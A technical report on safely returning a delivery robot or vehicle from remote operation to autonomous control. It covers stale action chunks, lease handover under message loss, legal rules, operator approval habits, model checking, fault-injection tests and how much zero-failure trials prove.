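A learned policy may keep its own queue of actions, because many recent policies predict a short sequence, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. For example, *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a policy, FastWAM, that generates 32 actions at once and executes only the first five before it observes the scene again. If the other 27 stay in memory when the operator takes over, the robot might execute them after the handback.

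In *HELP* (2026), the robot's software deletes old actions as soon as a person takes over. *RESETTLE* also discards the policy's pending actions when it intervenes, makes one recovery move, and returns control to the policy with a new observation. That intervention appears to come from software, but the same procedure would also suit cases where a person returns control.

Deleting the queue may not be enough if the policy uses its last chunk to build the next one. Large policies often compute too slowly for the robot to wait. According to *DiscreteRTC* (2026), one large model takes 321 milliseconds even when optimised for speed, while a robot's controller typically needs a new command every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Real-time chunking lets the robot continue with the old chunk while the policy computes the next. The new chunk copies the old one's actions for that period, so the two join smoothly.

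At 50 milliseconds per command, a 321-millisecond computation spans seven commands. If the old chunk is from before the handoff, the robot's first seven commands after the handback could continue a movement begun minutes earlier. This is an inference from how the technique works, not a reported failure. A stationary robot could avoid the problem by replacing those seven commands with commands to hold still, much as in bumpless transfer.

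The robot could also wait for a completely new chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) warns that waiting for every chunk causes visible pauses and changes how the robot moves, but a single pause before a stationary robot starts moving should do little harm.

Another technique, temporal ensembling, averages overlapping chunks. In *NestDex* (2026), the policy produces a new chunk at every step, so the robot has several predictions for the same moment and averages them. This could cause trouble if the robot's step counter stops during remote control and then continues from the same number. Suppose seven old predictions turn a wrist joint left at 0.4 radians per second, and one new prediction turns it right at 0.2. If all eight count equally, the result is:

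(7 × 0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 8 = 0.325 radians per second to the left

The policy has correctly chosen to turn right, but the wrist turns left. Deleting the old predictions at the handback prevents this.

Even a new chunk of actions can be out of date if the policy started computing it too soon. *VLASH* (2025) describes how a robot can keep moving while its policy computes, so that it starts the new actions from a different position than the one the policy computed from. At the handback, the policy should therefore start from an image captured after the operator's last movement ends.

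Some policies also use past observations. *Predict in Chunks, Revise in Spans* (2026) describes policies that store a history of observations and others that keep a recurrent state, a set of numbers that the policy updates at each step to summarise what has happened so far. The paper's own method also uses a record of the commands the robot has recently received.

An observation history can mix scenes from before and after the detour. If it contains nine images from before the stop and one from after the handback, the robot will seem to have jumped past the skip from one frame to the next. At ten images per second, waiting one second replaces all ten, but the history then shows a robot standing still. A policy trained on human driving may have learned that a stationary robot usually stays stationary, so it might not set off.

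A recurrent state is harder to refresh, because old observations can affect it long after they have left the history. Resetting it removes the old scene but also the record of progress, so the policy might restart the task. The robot could instead keep updating the state while the operator drives. The state would then be current, but it would reflect the operator's way of driving, which may be unlike anything in the policy's training.

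The record of past commands should include the operator's commands. If it contains only the policy's, the policy's next chunk of actions may continue a movement from before the operator took over.

There seems to be little published evidence on which of these choices works best after a person has been in control. For now, the operator can make the choice matter less by finishing her current step and returning control at the start of the next, because the policy then needs very little information about what came before.

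## The return sequence from the operator's last command to unsupervised operation

The delivery robot is back on the pavement beyond the skip, and the operator wants to return control. The robot's software has to take over, work out its position, make a plan, pass its tests and set off, in that order. If the robot worked out its position while the operator could still drive, one more touch of the joystick would make the result wrong. If it set off before she had seen its plan, she could only discover a bad plan by watching the robot follow it.

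The table shows one workable order, combining parts of published designs. A guard is a test that must pass before the action can happen. The operator holds lease 8 at the start. The times and distances are only examples.

| Step | Event | Guard | Action | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | The operator stops the robot | Two kinds of sensor show no movement for a second | Apply the parking brake | She moves to flatter ground and tries again |
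| 2. Request | She presses "return control" | A first round of return conditions passes | Block all motion | She keeps lease 8 and can drive again; her console names the failed test |
| 3. Change owner | Her console releases lease 8 | Lease 8 is the current lease | Retire lease 8, clear queued commands and give lease 9 to the autonomy | The robot stays still and the console repeats the release |
| 4. Refresh | The autonomy receives lease 9 | Two kinds of landmark agree on the robot's position | Update the controllers, map and task record | The robot stays still and asks her for help |
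| 5. Check | The refresh ends | Every return condition passes | Make a new plan | Retire lease 9 and offer her lease 10 |
| 6. Show the plan | The plan is ready | The whole path lies inside the robot's operational design domain | Number the plan and send it to her screen | Make another plan, or offer her lease 10 |
| 7. Authorise | She approves the plan | The approval names this plan and is under five seconds old; the quick tests still pass | Release the brake and the motion block | The robot stays still and shows a new plan |
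| 8. Observe | The robot sets off | Her link and picture stay live | Drive slowly along the plan | Stop, block motion and go back to step 5 |
| 9. End observation | She presses "finish" | The robot has covered 20 metres without a fault | Disconnect her and drive normally | She keeps watching |

From step 2 until step 7, neither the operator nor the autonomy can move the robot. Lease 9 lets the autonomy prepare to drive, but the robot can't set off until the operator approves the plan. The first round of tests avoids a pointless change of owner when, for example, a wheel is still hanging over the kerb. The second round uses the refreshed position, so it can catch errors the first missed.

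### A normal return

The operator stops the robot in the middle of the pavement, facing along it, and presses "return control". The first tests take two seconds. Her console then releases lease 8, and the robot assigns lease 9 to its autonomy and sends the console a confirmation. Her joystick no longer controls the robot, but her stop button still works.

Over the next five seconds, the robot finds its position from the line of the kerb and a doorway, discards the path that started on the far side of the skip, and sets its speed controller to start from a standstill. The return conditions pass again. The operator's screen shows the robot's proposed path as a line running 20 metres along the pavement and to the right of a lamp post. She takes four seconds to check that the line stays on the pavement and that nobody is standing on it, then approves it.

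The robot repeats its quick tests, releases the brake and drives at 1 metre per second. The operator watches it pass the lamp post on the correct side. After 20 metres she presses "finish", and the robot speeds up and continues without her. The whole return takes about 31 seconds, including the 20 she spends watching.

### When the acknowledgement is lost

Suppose a network fault blocks everything the robot sends for half a second, just as the robot acknowledges the release of lease 8. The operator's messages still reach the robot.

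| Time after the release | What happens | Owner in the robot's record | What the console shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The console releases lease 8 and switches off the joystick | Operator, lease 8 | "Returning control, not yet confirmed" |
| 0.06 s | The robot receives the release, but its acknowledgement is lost | Autonomy, lease 9, motion blocked | The same |
| 0.50 s | The console repeats the release | Autonomy, lease 9, motion blocked | The same |
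| 0.56 s | The robot finds that it has already retired lease 8, and repeats its answer | Autonomy, lease 9, motion blocked | The same |
| 0.62 s | The answer arrives | Autonomy, lease 9, motion blocked | "Robot in control, waiting to show its plan" |

For more than half a second, the robot's record and the console show different parties in control. This does no harm because the robot can't move. If it had started moving when it received the release, a longer fault would have left it driving with nobody able to see it.

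The console receives no reply whether the network lost the release or the acknowledgement, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Resending the release is correct in both, provided that the robot treats the repeat as the same request. If the robot treated it as a new request, it might issue lease 10 and start its refresh again.

Adding more acknowledgements can't completely remove the uncertainty. The robot could ask the console to confirm that the acknowledgement arrived, but the network could lose that confirmation too, as well as any further ones. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. A designer can only arrange the steps so that the robot stays where it is, whichever message is lost.

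The operator's approval in step 7 names lease 9 and the plan's number. She can't send it until her console has recorded lease 9, so its arrival at the robot confirms that the console's record is up to date. If the approval is lost, the robot stands still and she sends it again.

If the network stays down, the robot should wait perhaps a minute, retire lease 9 and send a new request for help as soon as it can. Another operator may then take lease 10. If the first operator's approval arrives late, the robot rejects it because lease 9 has expired.

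The robot should also report its owner, lease number and current step several times a second, so that a console can catch up after missing a message. The console should update its display from these reports, not from button presses. When the last report is more than a second old, the console should show the owner as unknown.

### Wolf and colleagues' state diagram

The closest published equivalent to the table is Wolf and colleagues' 2025 diagram of a vehicle's states and the changes between them. It covers a whole working day, from preparing the vehicle at its depot to switching it off.

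In the diagram, the operator makes three separate decisions that a single "resume" button would combine. First, she activates the driving software, which starts calculating a path while the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition. Second, she authorises the vehicle to move, a step the researchers call automation engagement. She may do this only if the vehicle can continue by itself and the reason for the stop has gone. Third, she decides when to end the monitoring that continues after the vehicle starts driving.

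Each decision can go wrong separately. An operator may be right to activate the software to see its plan, then right to refuse to let it move. She may also be right to let it move but wrong to stop watching two seconds later. In the diagram, she can stop monitoring at any time, but the table sets a 20-metre minimum because a vehicle that has just started moving has had little chance to show a fault.

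The diagram is less detailed about what happens after remote driving. If the vehicle can't continue by itself, the operator chooses an "alternative manoeuvre", which may be remote driving or some form of remote assistance. If she can't specify one, perhaps because the network is too slow, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition. Otherwise it goes on to monitored automated driving without a second stop or authorisation. That makes sense when she has only suggested a path, because the software never stopped driving. After remote driving, though, the software has to take back the steering, and the diagram has no separate step for this. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified this part.

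The researchers based the diagram on published literature and regular discussions among specialists in remote operation, automated driving, fleet management, mobile networks and vehicle testing. They also studied safety drivers' work at two sites through training documents, interviews and visits to the routes. Those drivers supervised less capable vehicles, so many of their tasks would not carry over. The researchers wrote that tests in real operation still had to validate the diagram. The diagram is a good checklist of states and transitions, but it can't show how often operators would make mistakes when using it.

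### German law since December 2025

Wolf and colleagues also matched each task in their diagram to German law. They translate the law's counterpart to automation engagement as "reinitialisation". The law allowed suggesting or approving a manoeuvre but prohibited remote driving, so they removed the remote driving path from the German version of the diagram.

That part of the comparison is now out of date. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, as heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports. The ordinance that permits this also limits delay and requires a wide camera view. It covers cars, buses and lorries, so it would not apply to a small delivery robot.

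The ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Verkehr regulates the start of remote driving much more closely than the end. Seven conditions must hold before an operator may start. For example, the system must have completed its self-test without a safety-relevant fault, the vehicle must be in an approved area, and the operator must confirm that she is ready. The section on a planned end has only two requirements, which don't apply if the car is empty. A sound must signal to passengers that remote driving has ended, and they must be able to see that it has ended for good.

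The ordinance requires operators to be trained in taking and returning control, but its section on ending remote driving sets no conditions for software that takes over. It also leaves the existing rules on automated driving unchanged. A company whose vehicles switch between remote and automated driving would presumably have to satisfy both sets of rules, so restoring the missing path to the diagram would not be enough.

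The expected first use avoids the problem. According to heise online, a Berlin car-sharing service will be able to deliver rental cars to customers' doors. The customer then takes over from the remote operator and drives the car away.

Two other rules affect an interrupted return. If the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, for instance because the link failed, remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause. The operator also counts as the driver as long as she controls the vehicle or is obliged to control it. Pressing a button halfway through a junction may therefore not end her responsibility, although courts would have to settle that.

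The ordinance may be open to challenge. It rests on a clause that allows temporary exceptions for experiments, and Germany's transport ministers had already said in October 2024 that this clause was unsuitable, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

### Ending the intervention by hand

In Wolf and colleagues' diagram, the operator watches the vehicle after it resumes. In another design, she sees the software's planned actions before she lets it resume. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), Le Large, Brecht and colleagues added remote help to an existing driving program without rewriting its other parts.

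An arbitration graph is a program that chooses between behaviours, such as following a lane or changing lanes. Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing. The researchers added "teleoperation" as a behaviour and gave it the highest priority. It can start when the car has stood still for a set time (25 seconds in their simulation). It continues until the operator sends a specific request to end it, even if the original problem has disappeared, so the car can't return to full automation without her approval.

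In one test, a simulated car stopped because it had mistaken a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the manhole cover |
| 31 s | The car requests an operator |
| 57 s | The operator moves the planner's stopping limit to a point beyond the cover |
| 61 s | She approves the path that the car proposes |
| 78 s | With the car past the cover, she returns control |

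The car followed a standstill plan until the operator approved the path. She then watched the car throughout the manoeuvre and could stop it. Before she returned control, her screen showed the path the lane-following behaviour would take next, so she could check it while she could still refuse the handover.

This is remote assistance, because the car's software did the steering. The same check would work after remote driving, and step 6 in the table is based on it. The design has no separate observation period after the handback, so a full sequence needs both the preview from Le Large and colleagues and the monitored drive from Wolf and colleagues.

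The design sends the operator's approval repeatedly instead of once, so losing one message makes no difference. The paper doesn't explain what the car does if the messages stop entirely, though a cautious designer would make it brake.

When the operator is responsible for returning control, her changes to the planner's limits stay in force until she does so. If she forgets, the car keeps a permission she meant only for the manhole cover. A console could remind her once the car has passed the obstacle, or the permission could expire after a set distance.

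The researchers tested only two scenarios, both in simulation, and did not measure how well operators judge the paths on their screens. They also left open whether an operator's input stays valid when the surroundings change. This question matters even during a short return, because someone could have walked into the robot's path in the four seconds that the operator in the example took to approve a plan. The table therefore limits the age of an approval and requires the quick tests to be repeated after it.

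### What operators need to see

The nine experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study laid out the steps of an exchange before rating what the screen should show. Each had at least a year's experience of remote operation. The researchers randomly assigned five to remote driving and four to remote assistance, and gave them a template that ran from self-driving to remote operation and back.

Three of the five experts in the driving group had the operator guide the vehicle back to a safe state, and three had her request self-driving. Two had the vehicle check its confidence, and two had it approve the request. Only one had the operator watch the vehicle drive itself afterwards. The others may still have thought this step necessary, since Wolf and Diermeyer warn that experts may have left out steps they considered obvious.

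The experts then rated each kind of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). These are some of their average ratings for the return to self-driving.

| Information | Remote driving group | Remote assistance group |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Control owner | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Signal delay | 1.40 | 0.75 |
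| Explanation of the software's behaviour | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Software's confidence score | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The experts clearly wanted the screen to show who had control during the return. They were less interested in seeing the software's confidence, which is consistent with the argument for checking the software's plan against the street instead of trusting its self-assessment. The groups had only four and five people, so one person's rating can move an average by a quarter of a point or more, and the smaller differences between the columns mean little.

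The researchers used the remote assistance ratings to design a clickable prototype and tested it online with 36 people, mostly men, with an average age of 26. Participants guided a car about 50 metres through a neighbourhood by clicking on photographs of the road. One version of the screen always showed the same information, while the other showed less when the car was driving itself.

With the changing screen, the average time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds and the average usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. However, everyone used the fixed screen first, then repeated the same scenario with the changing one, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. Twelve participants saw no difference between the versions. Eleven preferred the changing screen, four the fixed one, and nine liked both.

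These participants rated the control owner at 1.47, well below the 2.00 that the remote assistance experts gave it while the operator was in control. But participants didn't need to know the owner to use the prototype. Once they solved the problem, the prototype indicated that the car could continue and passed control to it, so they never had to decide whether the car was ready. The study helps in choosing what to put on the screen, but it doesn't test whether operators would notice a bad handback.

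### Manual or automatic return

Wolf and Diermeyer's experts did not settle who should start the handback. The operator could request it, the vehicle could offer it, or it could happen automatically. For remote assistance, one expert suggested marking a point on the planned path where the handback would happen. The vehicle would check that it was back on its original route and resume, and the operator could intervene. If an automatic handback wasn't possible, the operator would stop the vehicle and return control by hand.

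An automatic return saves time and doesn't depend on the operator remembering to hand back control. It suits remote assistance, where the software has been steering all along. It is much riskier after remote driving, because the software may be unable to determine why the operator has stopped, as in the Birmingham experiments, where the software and the operator took control from each other.

In *Prompt2Auto* (2025), a robot arm continues the task by itself when it detects that the operator's connection has dropped or become too slow. This is reasonable for a laboratory arm halfway through a learned skill, but for the delivery robot at the edge of the road, it would be as dangerous as letting the planner take over when the joystick sends no commands.

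Brettin and colleagues point out that an operator may drive past the boundary of the area approved for remote driving without noticing. If the return depends entirely on her, she could just as easily fail to notice that the robot can drive itself again. One of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts wanted the vehicle to tell her. After remote driving, it is probably best for the robot to offer to take back control and for the operator to accept. If she doesn't answer, the robot should keep waiting, since silence may mean that she has left her desk.

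### At a standstill or in motion

If the robot is stationary during the return, there can be a period when neither the operator nor the autonomous system is allowed to move it. The solution to the lost acknowledgement depends on that period. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so either the operator or the autonomous system has to be driving it throughout the return.

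A return while the car is moving therefore needs a different rule for the operator's controls. In the standstill sequence, the console switches off her joystick as soon as it sends the release. In a moving car, she has to keep steering until the car confirms that its software has taken over, because if she let go earlier and the network lost the release, neither she nor the software would be driving. If the network loses the confirmation instead, the car ignores her steering for a moment, which is alarming but harmless.

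The car also has to refresh its position, run its tests and show its plan while the operator drives. Some of this is possible, as Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, because a remotely driven vehicle can still detect its surroundings and check whether the conditions for automation are met. But the operator would have to judge a plan on her screen while steering through traffic, and the car would have moved by the time she approved it.

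Returning control while the vehicle is moving may be safer on a fast road, and it is the only option for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. It should preferably happen on a straight stretch, at a steady speed and with plenty of space. Wolf and Diermeyer leave the choice between standstill and motion to further research. For a delivery robot or a car on a quiet street, there is a strong case for stopping first, because it delays the trip by only a few seconds.

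Observation takes more of the operator's time than the stop does. If an intervention normally takes two minutes, a 31-second return adds about a quarter to it. Shi and colleagues consider monitoring unnecessary while a vehicle stays inside its operational design domain, which would make step 8 optional. Their rule works if the vehicle's position estimate is correct. After a detour, that estimate is one of the things most likely to be wrong, so a short period of observation seems worth the time.

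Shi and colleagues also argue that people monitor well only when they know what to look for. The console could therefore give the operator a specific task, such as "check that the robot passes to the right of the lamp post". Distance is a better measure than time for deciding when the operator can stop watching, because the operator learns very little about how a robot drives while it waits 20 seconds for a pedestrian.

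### When confirmation becomes a habit

An operator who approves 100 good plans a day may soon start approving them without looking. If so, step 7 adds a delay and gives the company somebody to blame without making the robot safer. This objection is serious. Neither Wolf and colleagues' diagram nor Le Large and colleagues' simulation resolves it, because neither measures how carefully operators check.

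One option is to let a robot resume without separate approval if it has only received advice and never left its domain. Operators would then be asked for approval mainly after remote driving, when their answer is less predictable.

The console can also require an action she can't do without looking. Instead of pressing "yes", she might click on the spot where the robot will be after ten metres, or on the person nearest its path. This takes a few more seconds, and she may eventually do it mechanically too. Making her wait three seconds before the button works is less effective, because she can spend those seconds looking at something else.

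A company can measure the problem by occasionally showing operators a plan with a deliberate fault. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. If 1 plan in 50 is a test, an operator who handles 100 returns a day sees 40 tests in 20 working days. If she misses 12, she catches about 70 percent of such faults, and the company can compare that rate across operators or screen designs. The test plan must carry a number that the robot never issued, so that the robot would reject her approval if it ever reached the robot.

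These measures would probably reduce careless approvals but not end them. The robot's tests and low starting speed therefore have to protect people even when the operator isn't paying attention. Her approval would still be useful, because even a careless one shows that her console has received the robot's latest lease and plan. It can't prove she understands that the robot is about to move.

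## Testing the return sequence before deployment

If an operator approves plans out of habit, the robot's own safeguards are the only protection left, so a company needs evidence that they work. It can begin by rewriting the return sequence as claims that a test could prove false:

- The robot never has two control owners at once.
- The robot never moves without an owner, except while it brakes to a stop.
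- The robot never carries out an old command, meaning one from an expired lease or one that a newer command has replaced.
- If any step fails, the robot is in a safe state within two seconds.

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as control having at most one owner. One counterexample disproves it. The claim that the robot stops after a failed step needs a deadline. Without one, no test could disprove the claim, because a robot still rolling after an hour might still stop later.

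The claim about owners applies to the robot's record. The console's display may lag half a second behind that record, as it did when the network lost the acknowledgement, so a test that required the two to match at all times would fail a sound design.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all four claims. Designers therefore need a fifth claim, for example that the return finishes within a minute if the network works, the return conditions pass and the operator approves the plan.

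### Searching every order of messages

A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified description of a system. An engineer describes the robot, the console and the network with a few variables, such as the robot's owner and the messages in transit, and writes rules for how each event changes them. From the starting state, the checker works out every state that could come next if a message arrives, disappears or arrives twice, a timer runs out, or the operator presses a button. It tests the claims in each new state and continues from there until it finds no more states. If a claim fails, the checker prints the events that led to the failure.

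Suppose the model records which of nine steps the robot has reached, which of three owners it has and whether its motion is blocked. That gives 54 combinations. The console has nine steps and three possible owners, or 27 combinations, and each of five messages is either in transit or not, which gives 32:

54 × 27 × 32 = 46,656 states at most

A laptop can check these in seconds. Adding the battery charge in whole percentages would multiply the total by 101, so an engineer would probably reduce the charge to "enough" or "not enough".

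In the next example, a programmer has forgotten the guard in step 3 of the return sequence, so the robot accepts a release without checking which lease it names. A checker finds this kind of fault.

| Event | Owner in the robot's record |
|---|---|
| The console releases lease 8, and the network loses the robot's acknowledgement | Autonomy, lease 9 |
| The console sends the release again, and the network delays this copy | Autonomy, lease 9 |
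| The robot fails its return conditions and offers control to the operator, who accepts | Operator, lease 10 |
| She drives the robot off the kerb to get round a second skip | Operator, lease 10 |
| The delayed copy arrives, and the robot treats it as a release of lease 10 | Autonomy, lease 11 |

The robot has acted on an old command and taken control from the operator in the middle of the road. Pressing "return control" would have blocked its motion, but she did not press it this time, so the autonomy could drive off.

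Ordinary testing would probably miss this fault. Suppose the lost acknowledgement and the delayed copy each occur in 1 of 100 returns, and the failed conditions in 1 of 50. If the three were independent, they would coincide about once in 500,000 returns, or about every eight months in a fleet with 2,000 returns a day. The real rate could be higher, because a bad network tends to lose and delay messages at the same time.

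### What a model leaves out

A model checker proves properties of a model, and the actual robot may behave differently. The code may not match the model, or the wheels may slide when the model treats them as stationary. Desai and colleagues' simulated drone crashed despite a proof of safety, because the proof assumed that every program would run on time.

People are harder to model than messages. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) models a robot called BERT 2 handing an object to a person, using PRISM, a model checker that can handle probabilities. Four of the model's nine parts describe the person's decisions, gaze, hand pressure, and hand position. Because the researchers were mainly interested in the robot's reliability, they assumed that the person was completely reliable and engaged with the task.

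A model of the handback that makes the same assumption would never include an operator who approves a plan without reading it. It is safer to let the modelled operator press any available button at any time and check whether the claims still hold.

Published designs for exchanging control contain similar assumptions. Chiou and colleagues note that they built their switching software on the assumption that the person and the robot are always willing to give up or accept control, although an operator might refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vehicle always reaches a suitable minimal risk condition safely, so a checker that used their diagram unchanged could never find a failed stop.

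Researchers can also compute a controller that meets the requirements, instead of checking a finished design. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) represents the robot as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The method changes the person's commands as little as possible while keeping the robot within its safety requirements. The paper applies it to a wheelchair and to an uncrewed aircraft on patrol. The probabilities for a handback would be hard to obtain because there seem to be no published figures on how often operators approve a bad plan.

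### A fault table for the return sequence

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. The table gives one set of tests for the delivery robot, using the step numbers from the return sequence. The times and distances are examples.

| Step | Injected fault | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drop the first release message | The console sends it again | The robot issues lease 9 once and stays still |
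| 3 | Deliver a second copy of the release 30 seconds late | The robot repeats its earlier answer | The owner and lease number do not change |
| 3 | Have a second operator claim the robot as lease 8 ends | The robot refuses and names the owner | The robot never has two current leases |
| 4 | Cut the power to the robot's computer | The robot restarts and requests an operator | The wheels do not turn, and the robot rejects a command recorded before the restart |
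| 6 | Move the robot half a metre sideways by hand | The robot discards its plan and finds its position again | It rejects approval of the old plan, and its new position is within 10 centimetres of the true one |
| 7 | Let the operator's session expire just before she approves | The robot rejects the approval, and the console asks her to log in | The brake stays on |
| 7 | Put a box on the path after the plan appears | The robot makes a new plan | It stays still until she approves the new plan, and never touches the box |
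| 8 | Freeze the camera image while the frame numbers keep rising | The robot stops and blocks motion | It is stationary within two seconds |
| 8 | Disconnect the operator's console | The watchdog stops the robot | It stops within 0.7 metres of where it was when the last message arrived |

The last distance is the robot's stopping distance. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 0.5 metres before a half-second watchdog times out and another 0.17 metres while braking at 3 m/s², for a total of 0.67 metres.

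The effect of a fault can depend on when it occurs, so testers can inject each of the nine faults just before, during and just after each of the nine steps, which makes 243 tests. They can then try pairs of faults, such as a restart during a network failure.

A robot that stays still will pass most of these tests, even if it stays still only because its battery is flat. Before each test, testers should therefore run the same return without the fault and check that it succeeds. They should also measure the result with something other than the robot's own sensors. If the robot slides down a wet slope on locked wheels, its log may still record a pass, but a tape measure and a camera on a tripod will show the slide.

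### From simulation to the street

A simulation can run the 243 tests in about four hours, at a minute each. It can repeat them with different streets, network delays and starting positions, but it can only reveal problems its programmers included. The simulated operator is often the weakest part. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) first reports simulations in which a simple control program replaces the operator. Such a program can't reproduce how people predict, adapt and react late, so the researchers added trials with people.

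The next stage, called hardware in the loop, connects the robot's real computer and brake controller to simulated cameras and motors, while the operator uses a real console. This stage can expose a program that runs too late when the computer is busy, or a radio that takes ten seconds to reconnect. Testers can also control the network precisely without special equipment. Khalil and Kwon delayed messages with the traffic-control tools built into Linux.

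A closed site adds real kerbs, slopes, mud and wheel slip. Testers can put a child-sized dummy beside the front wheel. They can also check whether two people can move the robot by hand without its sensors detecting the movement.

In supervised deployment, the robot works on real streets while an employee walks beside it with a stop button. This stage reveals situations that nobody thought to include earlier, such as a dog attacking the wheels. The employee's presence also affects the test, because passers-by may behave differently around an attended robot and the employee may stop it before anyone can tell whether it would have stopped itself. Testers should count each such stop as a failure unless the recordings clearly show otherwise.

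### The valve-turning team at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues prepared a humanoid robot called DRCHubo to turn industrial valves at the 2013 disaster-response trials held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their 2015 paper, *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*, shows how much a careful test programme can find and what it can miss. The operators marked the valve's position in a three-dimensional picture, previewed the planned movement and sent it to the robot, which then carried it out by itself while they watched.

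The team held 11 remote test sessions over three months, with one to three trials in each. The operators were in Worcester, Massachusetts, and the robot was in Philadelphia. During mock trials, the operators could not see the robot directly and had little contact with the people beside it. They often had delays of more than a second and lost more than 5 percent of their data packets, which was worse than DARPA had specified. The team did not record connection quality, so they could not later compare it with the robot's performance.

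The team's early scoring gave one point for grasping a valve, two for a full turn and three for three turns. After the first two sessions, the average was 2.26. Preparing the robot took 21.6 minutes on average instead of the scheduled 15. A hardware failure prevented any score in the seventh session. In the last session, the robot walked to three valves and turned each one fully within 30 minutes.

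In early tests, the robot sometimes hit the valve as it withdrew its arms, which caused falls. The team added points to the planned path to keep the arms clear of the valve. Further tests at the competition venue succeeded.

In the competition, the robot turned a lever and then a large round valve. After letting go of the valve, it lost its balance and fell forward. The team was not certain of the cause, but suspected a calibration error, weak balance control and an unexpected slope in the ground. The robot had not fallen in a similar way during tests.

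In the first ten sessions, the robot started in front of the valve. Only the last session included the walk to the valve, so the team had little chance to see how small differences in the robot's stance affected the task. The equivalent mistake for the delivery robot would be to test every handback from the middle of a level pavement.

The competition is relevant to testing the return because a realistic network and many successful trials did not make up for too little variety in the robot's starting position. It did not test a handback to unsupervised operation, because the operators kept watching.

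### Remote-driving trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials provide more evidence about remote driving than about returning control to the robot. In the human trials that accompanied the neural-network simulations, people drove with a gaming wheel and pedals over a 4G network, and the researchers compared their system with direct remote driving. They left the effect of packet loss for future work because isolating it would require injecting losses deliberately or measuring them precisely. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* measured packet loss and changes in delay on a real 5G network and compared them with how accurately people drove.

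Khalil and Kwon injected delays into their simulated drives, but a program steered throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a car could safely take control back from a person.

Hans and Adamy's work came closest to supervised deployment. They used their record of safety drivers' interventions to look for risky situations before a service removes those drivers. A company could study handbacks the same way by recording every stop during the observation period and either the return condition that failed or the person's reason for stopping the robot.

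Participants in Chiou and colleagues' study passed control back and forth, but the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, not to the messages that transferred control. No published trial seems to have injected faults at each step of a return to unsupervised driving.

### Operator drills and many requests at once

The valve-turning team also tested its operators. A captain kept track of the whole task, and four others handled the interface, the robot's software, its walking and the network. They used checklists and a "playbook" of known failures, and said a colleague's name before making a request. Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues report that this almost eliminated simple mistakes. Operators who worked alone were slower and usually could not recover quickly from errors. The team did not run a controlled comparison, and its members were gaining practice throughout, so the division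 of work may not fully explain the results.

A delivery company can't assign five people to each robot, but it can arrange for a second person to help when a return fails. It should also run drills of failed returns without warning the operator. On a closed site, testers could make the robot drift 10 degrees to the left during the observation period. At 1 metre per second, it would move a metre sideways and reach the kerb in about six seconds. The drill tests whether the operator presses stop in time. Some drills should put the operator under time pressure, because the pilot in the Nogales crash skipped his checklist in a hurry.

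The control centre needs its own test, because many robots may request help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. If 200 consoles each resend a release every half second because they have received no reply, they send 400 messages a second. If the server can handle only 300, its queue grows by 100 every second, and after 20 seconds a new message waits almost seven seconds. By then, an approval that expires after five seconds would always arrive too late. Operators would press the button again and make the queue longer.

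Consoles can prevent this by waiting longer after each failed attempt. The system may slow down and still pass the test, as long as no robot moves on an expired approval and normal service resumes once the number of requests falls. Testers should also stop the server completely during the surge and check that every robot stays in its safe state.

### How much 300 successful trials prove

Suppose a company carries out 300 returns and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

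(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.0099, or 1 percent.

If 300 tr 

ial handbacks produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. At 2,000 handbacks a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 20 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that. For larger numbers of trials with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost exactly this upper limit.

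| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day still possible at 2,000 handbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.7% | 174 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The valve-turning team ran at most 33 trials in its 11 sessions. Even if all of them had succeeded, a fall in the competition would not have been very surprising.

To show that the fleet has less than one failure a year, the company would need about 2.2 million successful trials, which is as many handbacks as the fleet makes in three years. A single failure among 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent. The company also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because a robot that refuses to move is much less worrying than one that sets off without approval.

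The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about the next. Suppose the company tests 30 returns at each of ten places, and success depends entirely on the place. If satellite reception is good at one corner, all 30 returns there will succeed. The company then effectively has ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Running every trial with the same robot, with the same operator or on the same afternoon causes the same problem.

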